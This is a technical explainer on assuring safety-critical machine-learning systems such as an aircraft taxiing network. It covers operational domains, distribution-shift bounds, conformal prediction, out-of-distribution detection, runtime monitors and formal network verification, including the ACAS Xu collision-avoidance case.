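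The team had not designed those simulations for coverage, and it now has a list of gaps to fill. But most of the reduction came from merging two variables. The system uses its previous advisory to keep its instructions consistent, yet a combination counts as covered no matter which of the nine possible previous advisories was in force. It also counts as covered if it contains a single recorded state, regardless of how the system behaved there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

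Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of values. Ten parameters with five bands each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, for a total of 1,125. Each image covers 45 of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 25 images, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

As in the earlier five-parameter example, such tests include low sun on a wet surface but can miss failures that also need a third condition. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of bands, so 40 images leave at least 85 untested. Faults in ordinary code often depend on only one or two settings, but a network combines all the pixels in every calculation, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on so few conditions.

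### Scenes that fit the same description

Even full coverage would leave a more basic problem, because the table describes a scene with ten values while the network responds to the pixels. Two images may fall in the same band for all ten parameters even though only one shows a strip of fresh sealant beside the centreline. The table has no parameter for sealant, so both images are inside the ODD, and the network may follow the strip.

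Kaakai and colleagues call such data points "novelty". They fall inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if the developer had included at least one more parameter. An incomplete table can also exclude legitimate cases. For example, their take-off function has an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed.

Adding sealant to the table would cover this case but multiply the number of combinations by five, and the next airport may have cable covers or lamp-post shadows. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that developers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the domain well.

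Dario and colleagues also tested how well an ODD check picks out the images that a network gets wrong. They trained a network to find the runway in synthetic images of the view from a landing aircraft. Their written ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position and attitude within a standard approach cone. The data had no weather records, so the check covered only position and attitude.

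By a strict standard of accuracy, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images of unfamiliar runways. The monitor rejected about a fifth of the images. The network was wrong on 22% of those and just under 20% of the rest, so the monitor barely separated the images the network got right from those it got wrong. A monitor that also checked the weather might do better, but these images were computer-generated and most of the errors were well within the geometric limits.

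The team then added fog, blur, excess brightness or sensor noise to the images. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change. The error rate rose to between 24% and 82%, depending on the type and severity of the change. The written ODD excluded fog, but the monitor had no measurement of it. The ODD did not mention sensor noise, so even a perfect monitor of the written conditions would have accepted those images.

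### Deriving the domain from data

Some researchers try to derive the domain from recorded operations instead of asking specialists to write it. The simplest method draws the tightest convex shape around the recorded points, but this shape includes any gaps between them. Others fit a statistical model of how the parameters vary together. Stefani and colleagues note that such a model can identify improbable combinations, but these must still be tested if the authority wants every combination covered.

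Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each recorded state. It equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new state x combines all of them:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two nearby recorded states each contribute 0.6, for example, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new state is inside the domain if its score reaches the threshold. Isolated recorded states get narrower bells than those with close neighbours, so the domain extends less far where data are sparse. If the developer also supplies states known to be outside, the algorithm narrows the nearest bells until those states score low enough. The threshold is set using held-out data so that at most a chosen share of valid future states, say 10%, should fall outside the domain.

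Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test states the method accepted were inside the true domain. But at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, largely because much of the domain was missing from the recordings. In a region the team had deliberately excluded, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of the states, compared with 4% for the new method. The new method's rate fell to about 0.6% when the team supplied examples from the region.

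These results support the method as a cautious description of where data exist. On synthetic problems it was about as accurate as the best standard estimators, and its main advantage is that the same data always produce the same domain. The 10% guarantee depends on future states coming from the same source as the held-out ones, an assumption that environment shift breaks. Christensen and colleagues did not evaluate such a shift or the effect of wrongly labelled states. They also warn that any unsafe conditions in the recordings remain inside the domain.

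The method works only with the parameters it receives. It could learn from taxiing records that a certain heading error never occurs at a certain offset, but if nobody recorded sealant as a parameter, it would place both runway images at the same point.

### Checking the limits and leaving the domain

EASA asks for a system that can monitor whether its inputs remain within the ODD, in both range and distribution. The system can check range from a single reading, but it needs many readings to detect a change in distribution, such as a growing share of dark images. By then, the aircraft may have been operating under the new distribution for a while.

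Range checks are simple rules, so engineers can verify them by conventional means, but the readings they use have to be independent of the network. If the monitor used the taxiing network's own offset estimate to check that the aircraft was within 5 metres of the line, a bad estimate could hide the exit it was meant to detect. Measuring the offset with satellite positioning would avoid this.

Some conditions have no direct sensor. Werner and colleagues give the example of weather in an image, which a system can only infer. Road friction is harder because it depends on the contact between tyre and surface. A car can measure it only when braking, accelerating or cornering hard enough to make its tyres slip slightly. Before that, it has to rely on indirect signs such as air temperature, wiper use, the look of the road or reports from other vehicles. A car whose ODD excludes ice may therefore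 detect that it has left the ODD only when it is already on the ice. Statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs can supplement these checks.

Once the system detects an exit from its domain, it can hand over to a person or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. In the standard classification of automated driving, a level 3 system may rely on a driver who is ready to respond, while a level 4 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts its own stopping manoeuvre. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time, so it must detect the limit of its domain at least that far ahead to avoid driving itself beyond it.

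What counts as minimal risk depends on where the aircraft is. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but stopping on an active runway would block landing traffic. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop. EASA's guidance describes a camera-based landing aid, developed with Daedalean, that disables its outputs when it detects unfamiliar images or high uncertainty. The pilots then have to continue without it.

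### Whether a narrow domain only moves the problem

A developer can make almost any system look safe by excluding the conditions in which it fails. Excluded conditions such as darkness and rain still occur, however, so a system with a narrower domain leaves it more often, and safety then depends on detecting each exit and handling it well. Defenders of narrow domains can reply that an authority can test a claim with stated limits. Nobody could design a test for the claim that a network taxis an aircraft safely in all conditions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, argues that clear limits reduce risk and improve predictability, and EASA ties its assurance evidence to the system's "declared operational domain".

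The earlier example used invented failure rates of one in 100,000 runs in ordinary daylight and one in 1,000 under a low sun. With low sun in 20% of the runs, the overall rate was about one in 4,800. If the developer excludes low sun but the check misses 5% of the low-sun runs, the failure rate over the runs that the system still performs falls to about one in 45,000, roughly nine times better. More than half of the remaining failures come from the low-sun runs that the check misses, so the objection is right about where the remaining risk lies. The exclusion also means that pilots have to taxi the aircraft themselves on 19% of the runs.

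The benefit depends on how reliably the system can detect the excluded condition. The system can calculate the sun's height from a clock and a position fix, so in practice the check should miss almost none of these runs. If the excluded condition were ice, with the same frequency and failure rate, and the check missed half of the icy runs, the overall failure rate would be about one in 8,300, less than twice as good as with no limit. A developer who cannot detect ice in advance would probably gain more by training and testing the system on ice than by excluding it.

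## Statistical guarantees when the data change

A developer who uses the taxiing network on an icy runway or at a new airport has test results from one collection of images and wants to know how far they apply to another. Statistical theory gives precise answers, but each depends on an assumption about how the two collections are related.

Suppose an engineer picks 1,000 images at random from a year of taxi runs at one airport, and the network misjudges the offset by more than half a metre in 20 of them. The 2% error rate also applies, roughly, to the images she left out, because she was equally likely to pick any of them. It may not apply to images from another airport, because they had no chance of being picked. The network could be wrong on every one of those images without changing the test results. Testing a million images from the first airport would only make the error rate for that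 airport more exact. A guarantee for the second airport therefore has to start from some limit on how much it differs from the first.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a widely used bound of this kind. They consider a classifier that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the aircraft is left of the centreline. It learns in a source setting S, where the images come with correct answers, and then works in a target setting T. If e(h, S) and e(h, T) are the shares of wrong answers that classifier h gives in the two settings, then

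e(h, T) ≤ e(h, S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

λ = min over g of [e(g, S) + e(g, T)]

In words, the error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus a measure of how different the two sets of inputs are, plus the combined error of the best single classifier g for both settings. If these three terms are 1%, 4% and 2%, the classifier will be wrong on at most 7% of images at the new airport.

The developer can measure the first term on labelled images from the old airport. Estimating the second term, the divergence d, requires images from both airports but no labels. Two classifiers of the chosen type may disagree with each other more often in one setting than in the other, and d is twice the largest difference between S and T that any pair produces. A change in the colour of the grass adds nothing to d if no classifier of that type responds to colour. Nobody can compute d exactly for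 most types of classifier, so researchers approximate such divergences by training another classifier to tell which setting an image came from. If it does little better than guessing, classifiers of that type can barely distinguish the two settings.

Only the last term, λ, needs labelled data from the new setting. Suppose a mechanic remounts the camera half a metre further out along the wing. The new images look much like the old ones, so d stays small. But the correct label for a given image changes from "on the centreline" to "half a metre off it", and no single classifier can be right about such images in both settings. This makes λ large, and the developer cannot detect the change from unlabelled images. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), bounds of this kind inevitably contain a term that cannot be estimated, and *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*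 (2015) attributes this to the lack of target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some classifier does well in both settings. This is often reasonable, but an authority would want the developer to demonstrate it.

The full theorem adds a term for sampling error in d, which grows with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the model. With a dimension of two million, as in the earlier example, reducing this term to ten percentage points would take about 170 billion unlabelled images from each setting. So for a large network, the bound is useful mainly for identifying what could go wrong.

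A few labelled images from the new airport can help more than many unlabelled ones. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that gives weight α to errors in the target setting and 1 − α to errors in the source. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), which falls to zero as α approaches 1. As α rises, the developer relies less on the two airports being alike but effectively has fewer images to learn from.

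### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each output of a trained model, whatever the model's design. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the early 2000s. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction.

For the taxiing network, the developer sets aside images with known offsets, say 999 of them, that were not used in training. Each image's calibration score is the distance between the network's estimate and the true offset. For a 95% guarantee, the developer takes the 950th smallest score, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. If this score is 0.6 metres, every estimate in operation gets a margin of 0.6 metres on either side, so an estimate of 0.4 metres becomes a range from −0.2 to 1.0 metres.

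The range will contain the true offset with a probability of at least 95% if the new image and the other 999 are exchangeable, which means that any order of the 1,000 images was equally probable. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 950 of those places it is no larger than the chosen score. This holds for any network, whatever the shape of its errors. To be exchangeable, the images must come from the same source and, as with the earlier test set, from many separate taxi runs.

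The 95% guarantee applies to the average over all images. If 5% of the images are taken under low sun, the range could contain the true offset 99% of the time in other light and only 19% of the time under low sun, and the guarantee would still hold. Developers can calibrate low-sun images separately, but only if they have enough of them and know in advance that low sun matters.

### How the promise weakens under shift

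When the new images come from a different distribution, the coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old distribution P and the new one Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q)

Here 1 − α is the original guaranteed coverage. If it is 95% and the distance is 0.2, the guarantee falls to 75%. Suppose that after a schedule change, 20% of the images show a kind of glare that never occurred in the calibration data, and the rest are as before. The distance is then 0.2. If the range misses the true offset in every glare image, the coverage is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, so the bound is only slightly pessimistic. The network might also handle glare well, in which case coverage would not fall.

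Because the distance is subtracted from the guaranteed success rate, the same distance matters more for stricter guarantees. A distance of 0.01 raises the permitted miss rate of a 95% guarantee only from 5% to 6%, but it raises that of a 99.9% guarantee from 0.1% to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase.

The distance between the two distributions is also hard to obtain. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating it as impractical without both probability densities, and nobody has a formula for the density of runway images. A developer can calculate the guarantee for an assumed distance but usually cannot confirm that the assumption is correct.

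Shifts that the deployed model itself causes, such as the sideways drift described earlier, are easier to handle. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) deals with this case. If the developer freezes the network, lets it operate and then calibrates on fresh data from the resulting conditions, the full guarantee applies again under those conditions.

### Data that are not exchangeable

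Barber and colleagues replace the assumption of exchangeability with a bound on the damage when it fails. The developer gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with higher weights for examples that probably resemble the next one. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes when example i and the new example trade places. For gradual drift, the weights can shrink by a constant factor, such as 0.99, with each step into the past. After a sudden change, the loss is at most 0.99 to the power k, where k is the number of examples since the change. With 100 new examples the bound still allows a loss of 37 percentage points, and with 300 it allows 5. Each example needs a true value, so the method recovers only as fast as correct answers arrive.

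Barber and colleagues tested this on 3,444 time points from Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values, while the weighted version covered 89.0% with slightly wider ranges. When the team shuffled the records to remove the drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the drift had caused the shortfall. Coverage was lower still when the location changed. In a test on the 2020 US presidential election, the ordinary method learned from counties in the Eastern time zone and covered only 74.3% of the results elsewhere.

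Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method, including theirs, can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new example bears no resemblance to the old data.

### Weighted and robust versions

A developer who knows how the mix of conditions has changed can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration example by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common such an input is in the new setting as in the old. In the earlier example of the airline's new schedule, low sun rose from 1% of runs to 20%, so each low-sun image gets a weight of 20 and every other image about 0.81. If the 999 calibration images include ten with low sun, those ten carry a fifth of the total weight, so the margin may depend heavily on a few images.

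The developer has to know this ratio or estimate it from a large set of unlabelled images from the new setting. The method also assumes that a given image still implies the same offset, which would not hold for the remounted camera. It cannot handle snow if the calibration data contain none, because there are no snow scores to weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) names label shift as one other main case where such weighting is feasible. In label shift, the true values change in frequency, but the distribution of inputs for each value stays the same. For example, crosswinds might make large offsets more common without changing how the runway looks from each offset.

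Distributionally robust versions need less detail about the shift, but they need a limit on its size. The developer chooses a set of distributions around the calibration data and widens the margin until the guarantee holds for all of them. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a set that allows small changes to many examples and large changes to a few. If the shift raises at least 97% of the scores by at most 0.1 metres, and changes the rest by any amount, then taking the 98th percentile instead of the 95th and adding 0.1 metres keeps the 95% guarantee. But the calibration data cannot show whether 3% and 0.1 metres are the right limits, and generous limits soon produce a margin wider than the aircraft's spare 1.5 metres.

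### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can bound the shift in advance, the system may still be able to detect it. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, during operation, inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A typical detector scores each image for familiarity and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls a check that inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

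Detection is difficult because the detector has to learn from familiar images alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their setting, a classifier trains on examples of known classes and must then assign each new example to one of those classes or flag it as belonging to none. The problem is learnable if some algorithm approaches the best achievable performance on every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data as its training data grow.

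Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is permitted, because the two may then overlap. An image of a damp runway might appear both in the training conditions and in conditions the developer considers new, and a detector could not tell from the image which it came from. They also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when the two kinds of data never overlap. The training images all come from one side of the boundary, so many different boundaries fit them equally well, and the unfamiliar images may fall where the chosen boundary is wrong.

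The positive results depend on restrictions. For fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The 8-by-16 taxiing images formally qualify, since the number of possible images is finite (about 10³⁰⁸), but the theorem guarantees success only as the training data grow without limit. More usefully, the theory supports detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. That probably covers a hangar wall but not a runway with slightly worn paint. Fang and colleagues conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

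Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size may vary with the case. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, which is weaker. However, this definition is hard to use for certification, because a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell when the data are sufficient.

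### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not reliably detect errors. An airport with red soil beside the runway may look quite unlike the training data and cause no trouble, while a strip of sealant in an otherwise ordinary image may cause the network to steer off the line. Barber and colleagues' theory supports this distinction because the loss of coverage depends on how the model's errors change. A large shift in features that the model ignores may therefore barely reduce coverage.

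How dangerous an error is depends on where the aircraft is. When the aircraft is on the centreline, it can usually recover from a 0.6-metre misjudgement, but the same error at an offset of 1.2 metres could take it past its 1.5-metre limit.

False alarms are also a problem. A detector that checks one image per second and wrongly flags 1% of familiar images will raise about six false alarms in a ten-minute taxi. Lowering the familiarity threshold reduces them but lets more unfamiliar images through. A monitor that predicts danger directly avoids some of these errors, but it needs examples of danger to learn from.

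### A safety monitor for flight tests

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor of this kind for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The monitor should warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit, in this case a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g.

The team simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. They varied the aircraft's parameters at random until they had 50 unsafe runs, along with many safe ones. The monitor uses a linear model to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart. It checks whether the predicted state is closer to the recorded unsafe states or to the safe ones. Conformal calibration on the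 50 unsafe runs sets the alert threshold so that the monitor should miss no more than a chosen share of the runs that become unsafe.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 10 data sets and tested it on 500 simulated trajectories. The miss rate stayed below the chosen level, and the monitor gave few alerts on safe runs. Removing the prediction step made the monitor worse at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. The only alternative that matched or beat the full monitor used the predicted sideways acceleration directly. That method works only when engineers can write down the safety limit.

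The results support the calibration method within the simulator. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the ranking argument can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. This guarantee assumes the real aircraft is another random draw from the simulated range of parameters. If the aircraft's behaviour lies outside that range, the 2% no longer applies. A quarter of a second is about as long as a simple human reaction takes, so a pilot would have little time left to act.

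### Fresh samples in a power grid

Grid operators need to know whether the failure of any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible line failure takes too long to repeat after each control decision, so operators score the failures with a fast approximation and skip the full calculation for those that look harmless. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, tested a cut-off score set from past data, which was meant to ensure that no more than 15% of the skipped failures would cause an overload.

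When the grid came under more stress than in the past data, the rate reached 50% to 86% on two of three public grid models. Weighting the old data by how common each score had become would not have corrected this, because the same score now went with a much higher chance of overload. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in helped, but on the largest model it could not bring the rate below about 50%. On that model, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of a group of failures that all caused one.

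Manoharan's remedy is to draw a new random sample of line failures for every control decision and run the full calculation on them. The method then chooses the highest cut-off that this sample supports with 90% confidence, and runs the full calculation on every failure above it. Because the sample comes from the current state of the grid, the guarantee requires no assumption about the past. It also doesn't depend on the approximation being accurate, since a poor approximation only increases the number of full calculations. Supporting a 15% limit takes at least 15 sampled failures without an overload, since 0.85¹⁵ is just under 0.1, and supporting a 5% limit takes at least 45.

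On the largest model, which has 1,354 nodes, 67.1% of the failures skipped under the historical cut-off caused overloads. Using fresh samples reduced this to 1.1% but required running 47% of the full calculations.

Manoharan produced most of these shifts by scaling the electrical load. A controller caused the shift in only one test, which used a 300-node model. Replacing the previous way of sharing out generation with a cost-minimising controller raised the share of line failures that would cause an overload from 30% to 61%. The historical cut-off then gave a rate of 16.6%, just over the limit, while the fresh samples gave 4.3% but needed 84% of the full calculations. This is modest evidence of harm from a controller's own actions, and the controller was an optimiser, not a learned policy. The guarantee also covers only the overall rate, so any given skipped failure could still cause an overload.

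The method would be harder to apply to taxiing. A grid operator has a complete list of possible line failures before acting, and a trusted program can compute the right answer for each. A taxiing aircraft must steer on each image before it receives the next. Satellite positioning could supply true offsets for a random selection of images, which would let the airline recalibrate after each day's runs, but the first run in a new kind of glare would still use the old calibration.

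### Bounding two sources of shift in a learned policy

Gahlawat and colleagues, who separate policy errors from disturbances and model errors, use feedback to limit the effect of both. They define the total gap as the largest expected distance, at any time during a run, between the real vehicle's state and the state that the expert would have reached in the model. They then insert a third path between the two, the one that the learned policy would follow in the model:

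total gap ≤ policy gap + uncertainty gap

The policy gap is the distance between the expert's path and the learned policy's path in the model. To limit it, the training method teaches the policy to match both the expert's actions and the rate at which they change with the state, so that the policy also responds correctly to small deviations. The bound on the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of expert runs.

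The uncertainty gap comes from gusts, model errors and unexpected starting positions. A second, handwritten controller predicts the vehicle's state, compares the prediction with the measured state and treats the difference as a disturbance. It then adds a smoothed correction to the learned policy's command. This controller requires no training, and adding expert data does not reduce its part of the bound.

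The guarantee requires the engineer to know how large the disturbances can become as the state grows, and how quickly the expert's control brings any two nearby paths together in the model. The policies must also be smooth to a known degree. In a simulation with four state variables, 20 training runs and 100 test runs, the learned policy worked as expected in the model but became unstable when Gahlawat and colleagues added disturbances. With the second controller, the gap stayed bounded.

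This simulation gave the controller the true state, so it leaves out the camera errors that matter most for TaxiNet. But its assumptions about the vehicle's motion are easier to check than those of the purely statistical methods. An engineer can often use physics and weather records to justify a limit on the force of a crosswind, but has no comparable basis for a limit on the distance between two distributions of runway images.

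## Mathematical proof: the network alone and the network in the loop

Setting a limit on the force of a crosswind, unlike making a statistical assumption, does not require knowing how often each wind occurs. Formal verification extends this idea to a whole analysis by proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. If a proof covers every sun height from 0 to 60 degrees, it still holds when an airline moves all its departures to the early morning. However, the proof gives no information about snow if the stated set contains none.

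### What a network verifier proves

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a property P of the outputs. It tries to establish that

f(x) satisfies P for every x in X

The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X for which P fails) or run out of time. For the taxiing network, X might be every image that differs from a recorded one by at most two grey levels in each pixel, and P might be that the estimated offset is within half a metre of the true one. Even for the small 8-by-16 format, X contains about 3 × 10⁸⁹ images, too many to test one by one.

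A very small network is enough to show how the proof works. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units. A ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation carries the range of the input through the network one layer at a time. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. The interval calculation misses this because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't track that both depend on the same x.

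Branch and bound recovers the true maximum by splitting the problem. When x is at least 0, the second term is zero, and when x is at most 0, the first term is zero. In both cases y is at most 1. In a larger network, the verifier bounds the output and stops if the bound is good enough. Otherwise, it splits the problem by input range or by the sign of one unit and tries again on each part.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1, without any split. But the lines leave gaps. At x = 0, the first line gives 0.5 while the ReLU gives 0. In deeper networks, these gaps build up from layer to layer.

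A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many units keep the same sign throughout X and don't need to be split into two cases, but known algorithms still take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

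Verifying a network can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from such puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause is true. In one such encoding, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The example clause becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For each variable x, the term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these terms zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every puzzle quickly.

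The worst case does not describe every case. Four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven ranked tools and 16 main-track benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

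The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Many problems concern whether an image classifier still gives the right answer when every pixel changes slightly. Others concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, database software, malware detection and the stability of a learned controller.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple baseline settled 1,551. These totals are somewhat flattering because 1,080 of the problems come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, all of which the winner settled. Without that benchmark, its share is 91%. The results also vary widely between benchmarks:

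| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 of 186 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 of 60 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 of 200 |
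| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 of 45 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations as well as its size. The winner settled every problem on the largest network but left more than a third of the problems unsettled on two transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the benchmark is a poor test of whether a verifier reports false proofs, because its designers had removed the problems for which they could easily find counterexamples.

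The input sets in many of these problems are also very small. The transformer problems allow each pixel value to change by 1/255 of its range. A benchmark on indoor robots considers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft moves much more than that, so a perfect score on these problems would not cover most of its operating conditions.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. In the worst case, a late programming error spoiled the counterexamples the tool wrote out. The organisers would like each verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. An authority could then rely on the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

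### Rounding errors

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. Suppose a badly designed network adds 100,000,000 to the offset in one layer and subtracts it again in the next. In exact arithmetic the output equals the offset, and a verifier can prove it. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers that can be represented near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. If the offset is 3 metres, the sum rounds to 100,000,000, the output is 0, and the aircraft steers as if it were on the centreline.

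Most networks have far smaller weights, and rounding changes only the last few digits of their outputs. This can still reverse the result when an output lies very close to the limit. The order of additions also affects rounding, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on a graphics processor and on the aircraft's computer. Converting the network to lower-precision arithmetic, as developers may do during implementation, makes the difference larger. The verifier's own calculations are rounded too, so it could round a bound of 1.50000001 down to 1.5 and report a proof that does not hold. Some tools, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, account for this rounding in their bounds.

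VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of such borderline cases. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property or came within a fixed tolerance of violating it. Suppose a network's output must stay below 0.5 and its true maximum is 0.49995. One tool could correctly prove the property while another submitted the input that produces 0.49995 as a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the judges would have to accept both.

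Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated set, and the judges run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the judges accept the counterexample. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still receives its points, but the judges cannot use that counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' software also rounds, so the rule makes the decision reproducible but does not establish the exact answer.

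A developer can avoid most borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter property. If rounding on the aircraft's computer shifts the estimated offset by at most a millimetre, a proof that the error stays below 0.499 metres is enough to guarantee the 0.5-metre limit. This requires a separate bound on the rounding error for that computer.

### ACAS Xu: correct advice and collisions

The best-known test case for network verification is an early version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for unmanned aircraft. A team compressed its large table of advice into 45 small neural networks, reducing its size by a factor of 1,000. Each network has six layers of 50 units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The system selects a network based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. It then advises a left or right turn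 at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or no turn.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it to prove properties of these networks. One property is that the system commands a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks in the competition's version of the problem, with a limit of about two minutes per check.

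Each of these properties concerns a single output. A command to turn does not prevent a collision if it comes too late, or if the system reverses it a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore set out to prove that the networks and the aircraft together avoid collisions. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They reasoned that a safe system should at least be safe under these ideal conditions.

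They also changed the system slightly by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then gives the same advice for all states in a grid cell, so running it once per cell is enough. This avoids reasoning about the network's layers, and it works for any type of network.

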